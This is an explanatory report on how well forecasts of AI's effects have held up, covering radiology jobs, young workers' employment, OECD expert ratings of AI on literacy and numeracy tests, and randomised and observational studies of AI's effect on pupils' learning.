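Cotra replies that some of these limits come from the shortcomings of present AI. Agents now need a lot of practice in each real setting, partly because skills learned in simulations and games don't carry over well. If they carried over better, a new agent could be competent from the start. She also argues against focusing on the last profession to be automated. Hospitals and courts may take decades, but AI companies can apply AI to their own research with few outside constraints, and the first large consequences could come from there. *Lab vs. Life* frames the same disagreement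 as whether developers can build very general AI without leaving the laboratory.

Narayanan told Cotra he would change his mind if he saw an agent reliable enough to do something like shopping or planning a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He would also change his mind if there were evidence from inside AI companies that staff were deferring to AI across broad areas, up to leading teams and moving significant sums of money.

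The evidence so far only partly meets Narayanan's condition. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that every department, including legal and recruiting, now uses Codex as its main AI tool. Engineers took until December 2025 to switch, while lawyers and recruiters followed around April 2026 after a much faster transition. At Anthropic, Claude led about a quarter of AI research and development work by August. But neither company has described anything like AI running teams or handling procurement.

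OpenAI's staff are also among the people most likely to adopt Codex, because they have generous access and work for the company that sells it. The figures overstate the change in how staff spend their day, because they measure Codex's share of the text that AI produces for them, and an agent that works for an hour produces far more text than a chatbot answering a question.

Stronger AI will most likely remove some limits and leave others. Better models should make fewer errors and need less skill from the user, and running them tends to get cheaper. It is much less clear why they would change who is liable for a mistake or how many haircuts people want. Forecasters would probably do better to ask which limit constrains a particular industry than to take a side in the general debate.

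### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, a period that has now passed.

Hinton was partly right about AI's ability. In a 2025 essay for *Works in Progress*, Deena Mousa describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025, American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. Most look for one kind of finding in one kind of scan, and they often do worse in hospitals that didn't supply their training data.

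The conclusion about jobs was wrong. Mousa reports that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025. Radiologists' average pay was about $520,000, 48% higher than in 2015. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke.

A list of radiologists' tasks would have shown part of the problem in advance. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks like supervising scans, teaching, and talking to other doctors. If AI did all the interpreting instantly and nobody had to check it, the same radiologists could handle about 56% more patients (1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56). Hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if demand grew by less than 56%. When hospitals moved from film to digital images,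 reading got faster and doctors ordered more scans.

Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may yet be right about the direction. His forecast is also a single case, which people retell because it failed so clearly, so it can't show that forecasts of job losses usually fail.

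Hinton also gave advice with his forecast, and such advice can affect whether a forecast comes true. In a survey of Canadian medical students published by Gong and colleagues in 2019, about one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said that anxiety about AI would stop them considering it. If many students act on such fears, the resulting shortage of radiologists raises pay, and the forecast looks even less accurate than it was. If American hospitals had taken the advice literally and admitted no trainees from 2017, they would now be missing something like five annual classes, or roughly 5,000 radiologists.

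Employers can make a forecast of job losses seem to come true before AI can do the work. A firm that expects AI to do junior work next year, for example, may stop hiring juniors now. Such reactions make forecasts about jobs harder to grade than forecasts about benchmarks, because a test score doesn't change when people hear a prediction about it.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed evidence of job losses concerns people at the start of their careers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. It sorts occupations by exposure to AI, using a version of Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, and tracks employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

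Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. About half of the 19% comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and the gap seems to come mainly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving, so the figure is not the share of young people who lost their jobs.

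Several details are consistent with an effect of AI. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers. The gap remains when technology firms are left out of the data, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also list findings that fit less well with AI as the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the researchers' choices. They call their results descriptive and say the data can't establish how much of the gap AI caused.

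SIEPR also notes that hiring of young people in exposed jobs turned down around 2022, when AI models could do very little. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates that March, months before ChatGPT came out. With extra controls, the decline among young workers isn't notable until 2024, when an effect of AI is more believable. So AI may well explain the later part of the gap but little of the earlier part.

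A measured productivity gain for a group of workers was a poor guide to the demand for them. In one study of a large call centre, an AI assistant raised the number of problems that novice and less-skilled staff solved per hour by 30% but did not raise it for the most skilled. A forecaster might have concluded that employers would want more novices, but customer service and software development are the two occupations where the fall in young people's employment stands out. Firms may need fewer novices when each one gets more done, or something else may be happening in the customer service industry.

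### Studies that find little effect

SIEPR finds little sign that AI has affected employment across the whole workforce. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. A large Danish study linked workers' use of AI to their employers' records and found that tasks had changed but employment, hours and earnings had not. In US census data, only 5% of firms report any effect of AI on employment, and as many report gains as losses.

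These results are good evidence against large job losses so far, but weaker evidence against losses in small groups, because a fall in employment among people in their early twenties can fail to show up in an average over everyone. Unemployment rates also don't reflect the difficulties of graduates who never find a first job in their field and take another kind of work. Firms that adopted AI grew their workforces by 10% over the next two years, but this may be because growing firms are more likely to buy AI.

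Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* argues that even robust early findings are weak signals, because past technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data. This lag is a reason to doubt that AI has already caused the gap among young workers, and also a reason not to be reassured by the Danish result.

### The latest figures

Goldman Sachs publishes a regular count of AI's effects on American jobs. Lichtenberg gives the latest numbers, which measure quite different things:

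| Goldman figure | Jobs | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs that companies blamed on AI, May 2023 to October 2026 | 208,000 | Misses hiring freezes and posts left unfilled |
| Net loss in industries that AI affects, as of June 2026 | 11,000 a month | Comes from a model, not a count |
| Construction linked to data centres, since 2022 | 319,000 more | Measured against the normal trend, and ends when the buildings are finished |

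The 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI come to about 5,000 a month, or roughly 0.3% of the about 1.6 million layoffs American employers make in a typical month. The number blamed on AI also swings too much to reflect changes in the technology. By another firm's count, employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October, about a thirtieth as many. A company may blame AI to look modern when it is correcting earlier over-hiring, or it may cut staff to pay for AI equipment. It may also leave posts unfilled because of AI and never mention it.

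Official figures show that payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still dipped to 4.0%, but Rainey explains that this was because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. These figures don't separate AI's effect from other causes. The same official report cut the estimates for September and October by 78,000 jobs in total, or 39,000 a month, which is more than three times Goldman's estimate of AI's monthly drag. An effect as large as Goldman's estimate could therefore be real and still be impossible to see in the headline payroll number.

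Some forecasts of much larger job losses cannot be judged yet. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The one-year mark has passed with unemployment at 4.0%, but the forecast runs until May 2030. Amodei has since brought up the Jevons paradox, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

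Goldman expects the losses to come later. In October its economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, with slower hiring reducing employment by another 3%. A year earlier, Briggs and a colleague had put displacement at 6% to 7%, within a range of 3% to 14%. Both estimates assumed that AI would raise productivity by 15%. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) links this timing to past recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and held steady while the economy grew.

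If firms do wait for recessions to automate, low unemployment in a healthy economy is weak evidence that AI won't displace people. Forecasters could also use this claim to explain away a lack of job losses until a recession comes. But the claim can be tested in the next recession. If it is right, employment in exposed occupations should fall further than in similar occupations with less exposure, and should not recover when the economy does.

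## What did tests of AI on school skills lead experts to expect for education?

Schools teach every child to read and work with numbers, partly because most jobs require both. If AI becomes better than most adults at these skills, schools may need to teach the skills differently or teach something else. The OECD has been studying this possibility since 2016, and its forecast for 2026 can now be checked.

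### Expert ratings of AI on an adult skills test

The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) assesses AI using the questions from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, an international test for people aged 16 to 65. The survey has 57 literacy questions, which test reading but not writing, and 56 numeracy questions. One numeracy question shows a salesperson's mileage logbook and asks how much she can claim for her last trip.

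In 2016, 11 computer scientists judged whether AI could answer each test question, replying Yes, No or Maybe. No AI system took the test. In 2021, a panel of 11, including six from the first round, repeated the exercise on a scale from 0% to 100%. Four specialists in mathematical reasoning added numeracy ratings in 2022. The OECD's *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* explains that the 2021 panel had to imagine that developers could spend up to a year and a million dollars adapting existing techniques to the test. A Yes therefore meant that somebody could build a suitable system, even if none existed.

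The OECD counted a question as solvable if more experts said Yes than No, ignoring the Maybes. A question with five Yes, four No and two Maybe answers counted as solvable, but one expert switching from Yes to No would have reversed the result.

| | 2016 | 2021–22 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy questions AI could answer | 55% | 80% | 100% |
| Numeracy questions AI could answer | 80% | 66% | 100% |

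The later numeracy figure rises to 73% if confident ratings get more weight and each Maybe counts as half a Yes. For comparison, the average adult gets about 50% of the literacy questions and 57% of the numeracy questions right.

AI's literacy skills improved most on the hardest questions, where the share it could answer rose from 20% to 70%. The OECD attributes the improvement to large language models, which developers began releasing in 2018.

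### Why numeracy appeared to fall

The numeracy figures suggest that AI got worse with numbers in five years, which the OECD calls implausible. A change in the panel partly explains the result. When the OECD counted only the six experts who took part in both rounds, the share of numeracy questions that AI could answer rose at every level of difficulty.

Even among those six, Vasile Rus alone had a large effect on the average. His average numeracy rating fell from 70% in 2016 to 2% in 2021 because by then he was imagining a more general system that could handle such tasks as flexibly as a person. The average rating of all six experts rose from 58% to 67%, but without Rus it would have risen from 56% to 80%.

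The rest of the panel also disagreed about what they were rating. Some experts thought developers could train a system to answer the logbook question by showing it enough similar tables. Others agreed but still gave a low rating because they doubted the same system could handle the test's charts, maps and pictures. Five experts rated AI low on almost all the numeracy questions, while four gave mainly high ratings. At least two-thirds of the experts with a definite opinion agreed on only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions, compared with 48 of the 57 literacy questions.

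Both camps thought that developers could build a collection of narrow programs to pass the test, and that AI with general mathematical ability was still out of reach. One expert could therefore give a high rating and another a low one even though they largely agreed about the technology.

The OECD gave the four specialists more information about the test and told them to imagine a single system for all the questions. They said the task was clear, but their ratings still ranged from very low to mostly high. The specialist who gave the lowest ratings judged AI techniques as they stood, while the other three allowed for further development, which they thought would probably succeed within a year. The lowest rater also expected AI to reach that point within a year.

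The numeracy trend is less reliable because the experts' idea of "AI" changed between the two rounds, so their ratings didn't measure the same thing. The literacy trend is more believable because experts agreed more about those questions, and the six who rated AI both times reported an even larger rise, from 48% to 85%.

### Did AI solve both tests by 2026?

After ChatGPT came out, the OECD gave OpenAI's models real questions from PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds. The mathematics results are in the OECD's *Putting AI to the test*, and the other results are in its *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*.

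| Subject | GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 73% | 85% |
| Science | 66% | 84% |
| Mathematics | 35% | 40% |

Both models beat the average student in reading and science. In mathematics students got 51% of the questions right, well ahead of either model.

The reading results fit the panel's 80% for literacy, but the mathematics results fit its 66% for numeracy less well. The panel had put AI above the average adult in numeracy, yet GPT-4 did worse in mathematics than the average 15-year-old. Both findings could be right, since the tests differ and the panel was rating systems that developers had adapted to the task. But 66% was probably too high for the AI that people could use in early 2023.

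By 2026 models were doing far better on much harder tests, such as the gaokao and FrontierMath. These results are indirect evidence about the adult survey, but they leave little doubt that a model can multiply a salesperson's miles by a rate and add a daily allowance.

The test results are weaker evidence of how well AI handles the charts and pictures that worried the panel, because errors in visual perception caused most of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. But models would probably do better on ordinary charts, because that test contains only questions that at least one model had answered wrong.

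The forecast was therefore very probably right by its own standard, which counts a question as solved if most experts think AI could answer it. The claim that a model gets the whole survey right every time would be much stronger. Even with an independent 99% chance on each of the 113 questions, a model would answer all of them correctly only about a third of the time.

These experts avoided the excessive caution of many benchmark forecasters, but their forecast of 100% could not have turned out too low. It also didn't indicate how far AI would go beyond the test. Earlier forecasts were lower. In 2016, three of the experts, the panel's most sceptical members on numeracy, predicted that AI would be able to answer 40% of the hardest numeracy questions by 2026. The panel as a whole judged that AI could already answer about 75% of them in 2016.

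### Policy advice that depended on AI's weaknesses

The report's final chapter, *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*, considers how education systems might respond. One option is to raise workers' skills above AI's level, to Levels 4 and 5 of the adult survey. In Finland, which performed best in literacy, only 25% of workers had reached those levels, compared with 10% in the median country.

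Another option is to concentrate on the parts of reading that AI does worst. The panel thought AI could answer 94% of the questions that involve finding information, 71% of those about how parts of a text relate, and 44% of those that require evaluating a text. The OECD suggested that strengthening people's ability to evaluate texts would give them an important advantage over machines. But the average adult has a 37% chance of answering an evaluation question correctly, so the experts rated AI above the typical reader even on these questions.

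Both responses relied on limits in AI that the same experts expected it to pass by 2026, five years after most of them gave their ratings and three years after the report came out. The OECD acknowledged that, if the forecast was right, even very good reading and numeracy might not be enough to compete with AI, and schools might have to shift towards teaching pupils to work with it. It presented the two approaches as stages, with many countries first raising skills and then making this shift as AI improved.

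The first stage would take far longer than the forecast allowed. The survey covers a 50-year age range, so even if every school leaver reached Level 4 from now on, only about a tenth of the adult population would change in five years. Literacy had changed only marginally across 19 countries in the 13 to 18 years between two earlier surveys. The OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* reports that results have since largely fallen or stood still in most member countries. Younger people are not reversing the decline. The OECD's *PISA 2025* (2026) reports that 15-year-olds' average reading score fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, equivalent to about a year and a half of learning.

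Curricula also change slowly. Fuster Rabella (2025), in *Evolving AI capabilities and the school curriculum*, estimates that pocket calculators took about two decades to gain wide acceptance in education. In 1980, America's association of mathematics teachers called for less pencil-and-paper calculation with numbers of more than two digits. Only about a fifth of American middle school pupils said they had access to calculators in mathematics lessons in 1986, but 81% did by 1992. So schools may take years to decide to use a tool, but can then adopt it quickly.

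The OECD's newer plan to teach pupils about AI faces the same difference in speed. In June 2026, the OECD published a framework for AI literacy, which covers understanding how AI works, judging its output and using it responsibly (Digital Watch's *OECD publishes AI literacy framework for schools*). PISA will test media and AI literacy in 2029. AIhub's *Why we should be skeptical of the hasty global push* (2025) criticises this timetable as rushed. Three years is a short time to prepare teachers, but even at the slower rate in METR's data, AI time horizons would grow about 35-fold in that time. Lessons on checking a source should stay useful for longer than lessons on operating a particular chatbot.

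Some of the 2023 advice doesn't depend on AI's limits. Good readers find it easier to learn other subjects and to judge whether a claim is credible. The OECD considered strong literacy and numeracy much more important as a foundation for other skills than as a way to outperform AI.

### What a score reveals about a person and about a model

A short test can measure a person's reading because people who are good at one reading skill are usually good at others. The adult survey relies on this pattern to place people and questions on the same scale. An adult in the middle of Level 2 can answer about 92% of the Level 1 literacy questions but only 26% of those at Level 3.

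Questions that are easier for adults need not be easier for AI. The experts thought AI could answer 75% of the numeracy questions at Level 2 but only 67% of the easiest ones, of which a Level 2 adult answers 89% correctly. The OECD compared AI's numeracy with adults' at Level 2 or Level 3, depending on the difficulty of the question. A person and a program with the same total score could fail on different questions, so the program's level would be a poor guide to which jobs it could do.

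A program may also answer correctly using a method that works only on the test. Some experts pointed out that AI could answer certain literacy questions by finding the passage whose wording best matched the question. A person who finds the right passage has usually understood it, but a program that matches words might fail if the question were rephrased.

This objection applies less to present models than to the systems the panel had in mind. The same model can read an article, do a calculation and explain both, so a good score is less likely to come from a tool that works only on one kind of question. But a model's training data may still include the test questions, and its mistakes are still concentrated in areas such as vision. A school choosing a reading assistant would therefore learn more from testing the assistant on pupils' own texts than from its level on an adult survey.

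### Should pupils learn what AI can already do?

Fuster Rabella argues that what schools should teach depends on what a society values. Even a perfect measurement of AI's abilities would not settle that choice. Schools prepare pupils for work and public life, pass on a culture, and help young people think for themselves. AI's performance bears most directly on preparing pupils for jobs. A pupil might study history to understand their country, and a model's ability to write a good history essay doesn't make that less worthwhile.

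Practising a task that AI can do may still help pupils learn other skills. Spelling and handwriting help young children learn to read, and people often work out what they think by writing. A school that stopped teaching these skills because AI had mastered them could damage abilities it still wanted pupils to have.

But such links between skills can be weaker than people assume. Schools have often taught reading and writing separately, and some of the benefit of handwriting may come from seeing letters in many forms. In mathematics, research challenged the belief that pupils had to master written arithmetic before they could learn advanced ideas. American test results from around 2000 showed no significant relationship between calculator use and scores among nine- and ten-year-olds. Among 13- and 14-year-olds, classes that used calculators more often tended to score higher, but this doesn't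 prove that calculators helped, since stronger classes may have used them more.

Calculators, computers and search engines moved teaching away from routine work and towards reasoning. Fuster Rabella compares this to climbing a ladder, and warns that AI may already have reached the next rung. So "teach whatever AI can't do" is a poor long-term rule. A curriculum takes years to write and a child spends more than a decade in school, but a subject chosen that way loses its justification as soon as a new model masters it.

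Fuster Rabella describes three scenarios for schooling, which depend on where AI advances fastest:

- AI improves fastest at things people mostly learn without formal teaching, such as speech, movement and everyday reasoning. School subjects then stay much the same, and more people need to reach a high standard in them.
- AI improves fastest at either basic skills, such as reading, or professional skills, such as medicine. Schools then change the balance between the two.
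- AI improves quickly at both basic and professional skills. Societies may then have to reconsider how long schooling lasts and what it is for.

The 2026 test results for computer work look most like the third scenario. But the scenarios describe what AI can do, and employers may take years to change the work that schools prepare people for. A school system that planned only for the third scenario could leave pupils unprepared for jobs that still exist when they finish school.

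At a workshop in September 2024, researchers in science education tried a different method. They imagined a future in which AI does much of today's scientific and technical work, and asked what pupils would still need from science lessons. Their priorities included how scientists establish knowledge, which questions science can't answer, and broad ideas such as evolution and climate change. This was a single American pilot, but its conclusions would still hold if AI became good at explaining evolution, because they concern what citizens need to understand.

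### The capability indicators of 2025

In June 2025 the OECD published the AI Capability Indicators, a broader measure that more than 50 experts had developed over five years. It rates AI on nine human abilities, including language, problem solving, social interaction, vision and handling objects, each on a five-level scale leading up to full human equivalence. AI reaches a level when it can accurately and consistently do the kinds of things that level describes. The experts based their ratings on evidence such as benchmark results, so the new measure relies less on imagined systems than the adult-skills study did.

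The OECD's *From PISA to AI* reports that language models reached Level 3 in language and that AI also reached Level 3 in knowledge, learning and memory. In creativity, the highest level reached was also Level 3, by systems such as Google's AlphaZero, which is known for playing board games. In problem solving, older systems built on explicit rules reached Level 2, while language models reached only Level 1 because they make false statements and perform unreliably.

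These ratings again leave it unclear whether "AI" means one general system or many narrow ones. Forecasters who take the highest rating on each scale combine the abilities of a language model, a game-playing program and rule-based software, which an employer can't buy as one product. If they use only the ratings of language models, they describe a real kind of system but miss what other kinds can do.

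The indicators make it harder to mistake an exam result for a general ability. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* notes that AI already outperformed students on PISA, but the OECD judged it to be well behind people on all nine scales. The OECD also states that the ratings can show where change is technically feasible but not what pupils should learn.

The OECD's scales are less successful at keeping up with AI. The first ratings covered systems released up to the end of 2024 and left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, so the Level 1 rating for language models' problem solving soon looked out of date. The OECD said it would update the scales in early 2026. Even with regular updates, forecasters would have few data points, and the levels are so far apart that a model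 could improve a great deal without its rating changing.

Applying the indicators to teaching takes further guesswork. The OECD tentatively suggests that adapting lessons to pupils' different needs requires Level 5 language and social interaction and Level 4 problem solving. By that standard, the AI of 2024 was far from ready. But these levels describe how teachers do the task. A program that tracked which fraction problems a pupil kept getting wrong could choose a suitable next exercise without understanding the pupil's mood. A trial could measure whether the pupil would learn as much that way.

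## What has AI done to learning so far, and would more capable AI do the same?

Researchers have run trials in which pupils study with an AI program and later take a test without it. Some found gains and others losses, but good evidence of either is scarce. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) cites a Stanford review of more than 800 studies of AI in education, only about 20 of which gave credible evidence of cause and effect.

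A pupil with a chatbot can hand in excellent homework and understand none of it, so marks for work done with AI measure the pupil and the chatbot together. Researchers need a test without AI to find out what the pupil has learned.

### Two trials in schools

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomly assigned nearly 1,000 high school pupils to three groups in a trial of AI help with mathematics. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but withheld answers and gave hints that teachers had designed. A control group had no AI. According to PsyPost, the trial ran in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions.

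During practice, GPT Base raised marks by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%, so a head teacher who saw only those marks might have bought either product. In the exam that followed, which students took without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group lost little or nothing.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team at Google and the education company Eedi, 2025) reports a benefit from a smaller British trial, which involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools in May and June 2025. When pupils got a question wrong on Eedi's mathematics platform, they received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. The type of help was again assigned at random.

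After help from LearnLM, pupils got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a written hint. The lead over human tutors could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The lead over written hints is much more certain. But one multiple-choice question is weak evidence of what pupils will remember in a year, and human tutors supervised the AI throughout. They approved about three-quarters of its messages with at most a trivial change, and stepped in most often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had run out of patience. Google and Eedi also have an interest in the result.

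### The Chinese learning penalty

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) examined what happens when pupils choose on their own to use AI, using 30 months of records on 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. The share of pupils there using AI rose from almost zero in 2022 to about 80% by June 2025, mostly with Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

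In this non-randomised study, the researchers measured how pupils' marks changed after the pupils started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among pupils who never used it.

After about six months of AI use, homework marks were 18% higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but marks in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. The 20% is a percentage of the average mark, so an average of 70 out of 100 would fall to 56. Researchers usually report effects on learning in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread, and a 20% drop in marks is not the same as a drop of 0.2 SD.

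The loss was 1.4 SDs, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the year group to roughly the bottom 8%. The figure is this large partly because the researchers averaged seven to nine subjects, which evens out each pupil's good and bad results and makes the SD smaller. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 SD.

There is good reason to think AI caused at least part of this. Before pupils started using AI, their exam marks and trends were almost identical to those of non-users. Marks fell by 5% among pupils who reported using AI for up to an hour a week and by 30% among those who reported five hours or more. Only five pupils in the whole sample had a fall of more than 20% over six months without using AI, which makes it less likely that users started using AI because they had stopped caring about school and would have done badly anyway.

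The size of the loss is harder to believe than its direction. Pupils saved only 5% to 6% of their weekly study time on homework, which seems too little to lower exam marks by a fifth. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is unusually valuable practice and that pupils probably used AI for other work too. The pattern across subjects is also odd. Marks fell most in social science subjects, by 27% on average, yet only 30% to 40% of pupils reported using AI in any subject other than mathematics and English. If the loss came only from pupils who used AI in those subjects, their marks would have had to fall by more than half. Perhaps bad study habits spread from one subject to another, or something besides AI also lowered marks.

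The study also reports losses of 24% on the high school entrance exam and 18% on the gaokao among pupils who had used AI for at least two years. These pupils had started by mid-2023, when few pupils in the county used it. Across all users, the loss was about 7% on both exams.

### Users and non-users in PISA

The OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the PISA 2025 results, compares 15-year-olds who use chatbots with those who don't. Pupils who used AI for specific tasks, such as summarising a text or drafting an assignment, scored about 20 points lower in science than those who didn't. The OECD equates that gap to about a year of schooling. Pupils who used AI weekly for the general purpose "to help me learn" did about as well as non-users.

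A gap like this can appear even if AI has no effect at all. Imagine 50 struggling pupils who average 450 points and 50 others who average 500. If 40 of the struggling pupils use AI and only 20 of the others do, users will average 467 and non-users 488, a gap of 21 points. The OECD adjusts for family background, but two pupils from similar families can still differ in how well they were doing before they started using AI.

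Hong (2026), in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, reports the OECD's warning that these results don't prove that AI lowers science scores, since they may also depend on which pupils choose to use it and for what. Among pupils who used AI to help them learn, those who rarely did so scored slightly lower than moderate users. This supports the warning, because we would expect the opposite if every hour of AI use did a little damage.

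PISA is more useful as a check on very large estimates. In OECD countries, 46% of pupils use AI at least weekly to help them learn. PISA's scale has a standard deviation of roughly 100 points, so if each of those pupils had lost as much as the Chinese pupils lost in mathematics, the average score would have dropped by nearly 40 points. According to the OECD, average science scores were stable between 2022 and 2025. Something else might have offset a loss that large, but the typical loss in these countries was more likely far smaller. Reading and mathematics scores did fall, but that decline began before ChatGPT existed.

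### Teachers who built their own tools

The largest randomised trial so far found a clear gain in learning. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked university teachers to design AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Classes were randomly assigned to use the tools immediately or after waiting a term.

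Each teacher built something different, so the trial didn't test any single model or product. Some made tutors that set practice questions, and others made simulated clients for students to interview. Most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer.

On exams without AI, scores rose by 0.32 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59 SD, or from the 52nd percentile to the 72nd. The interval is wide for a trial with 7,200 students because the trial randomized whole classes, and only 44 class-terms in the experiment had usable exam results. Li and colleagues found no significant change in engagement or satisfaction.

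They credit the gain to letting teachers design the tools. That may be right, but the trial compared these tools with ordinary teaching, not with tools someone else had designed. LearnLM, which the schools' teachers didn't design, also did well.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Did chance decide who used AI? | Who chose or designed the tool | Length | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
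| Bastani and colleagues | Yes | Researchers | Four sessions | 17% lower with GPT Base, little change with GPT Tutor |
| LearnLM team | Yes | Google and Eedi | Up to two months | 5.5 points above human tutors, 10 above written hints |
| Strömberg and colleagues | No, users against non-users over time | Pupils | Up to 30 months | 20% lower after six months |
| OECD, PISA 2025 | No, users against non-users at one moment | Pupils | One survey | About 20 points lower for some uses, no gap for others |
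| Li and colleagues | Yes, by class | Their own teachers | A term or more | 0.32 SD higher |

These five results all come from tests taken without AI. Many other studies let people use AI during the test, which helps to explain why so many report large gains. GPT Base would also have counted as a success if it had been tested that way.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from whether the AI taught pupils or did the work for them. The Turkish trial gives the clearest evidence, because GPT Base and GPT Tutor used the same model on the same lessons. In China, 81% of pupils who had used AI for more than five months finished their homework faster than even the quickest non-users, got high marks for it, but did badly in exams. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam marks to them. This comparison is weaker because pupils chose how long to spend, but these slower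 users' earlier marks had been about average, so they weren't simply the best pupils.

Ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning. Reyes describes a randomised trial in which 211 undergraduates learned a new concept and wrote about it. Those with off-the-shelf AI learned more, and the gains lasted at least a week. They spent less time drafting and more time reading and looking things up. Students who had asked the AI to explain ideas improved more in their later unaided writing. For those who had it generate text, the early improvement in quality vanished once they lost access. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, 2025) replaced ordinary homework with GPT-4 sessions in randomly chosen high school classes. Pupils learned at least as much as before, and one group learned significantly more.

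A trial can show that a tutor works when pupils use it without showing that many would choose to use it. Pupils in a trial use the tutor because the researchers gave it to them, but at home they can use whatever they like. Strömberg and colleagues point out that free or cheap tutoring tools already exist in China, and most pupils in their study didn't choose them. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* draws a similar contrast between the tools its teams carefully design and what pupils do with AI on their own.

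A study's length could bias its results in either direction. The Chinese losses were small in the first month and took about six months to reach full size, perhaps because pupils had to learn to get a general chatbot to do their homework. GPT Base caused harm within a single session, possibly because the researchers had already loaded the exercises into it. Short trials could miss both harm that builds up slowly and the benefit of a tutor that fills gaps in a pupil's knowledge one by one. Novelty can also make a tool look better than it is, and Li and colleagues observed few classes using their tools for a second or third term.

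### What better models would change

Some of the harm in the Turkish trial may have come from a weak model. The Hechinger Report reported that the chatbot got only about half of the mathematics problems right. It used the wrong method 42% of the time and made arithmetic errors 8% of the time. Pupils who copied its working could have learned the wrong method. Today's models would rarely make such mistakes in mathematics at this level. Even in the UK trial of 2025, tutors found only five factual errors in LearnLM's 3,617 messages. Harm from wrong answers should mostly disappear as models improve, however the tool is designed and whatever motivates the pupil.

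Harm from skipping the work has a different cause. Pupils in the Turkish trial often just asked for the answer, and a correct answer gives them no more practice than a wrong one. Better models can also do more kinds of work for pupils. In a study described by FutureEd, high school students were spending 31% less time on online math word problems by late 2025 than before, and college students 27% less, while time on graphing problems had hardly changed. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but drawing a graph in the software takes more effort. A model that can read the screen and control the mouse removes that extra effort.

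The only direct evidence so far on how this harm changes over time is mildly encouraging. Among Chinese pupils who had used AI for five months, the loss shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, while chatbots improved enormously. It shrank by about as much among pupils who had all started in October 2022, so newer users don't explain the decline. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils or teachers were adapting. Better models may also have helped by giving better explanations, and the data can't separate the two effects. Still, the figures are evidence against the view that every improvement in AI will make the harm worse.

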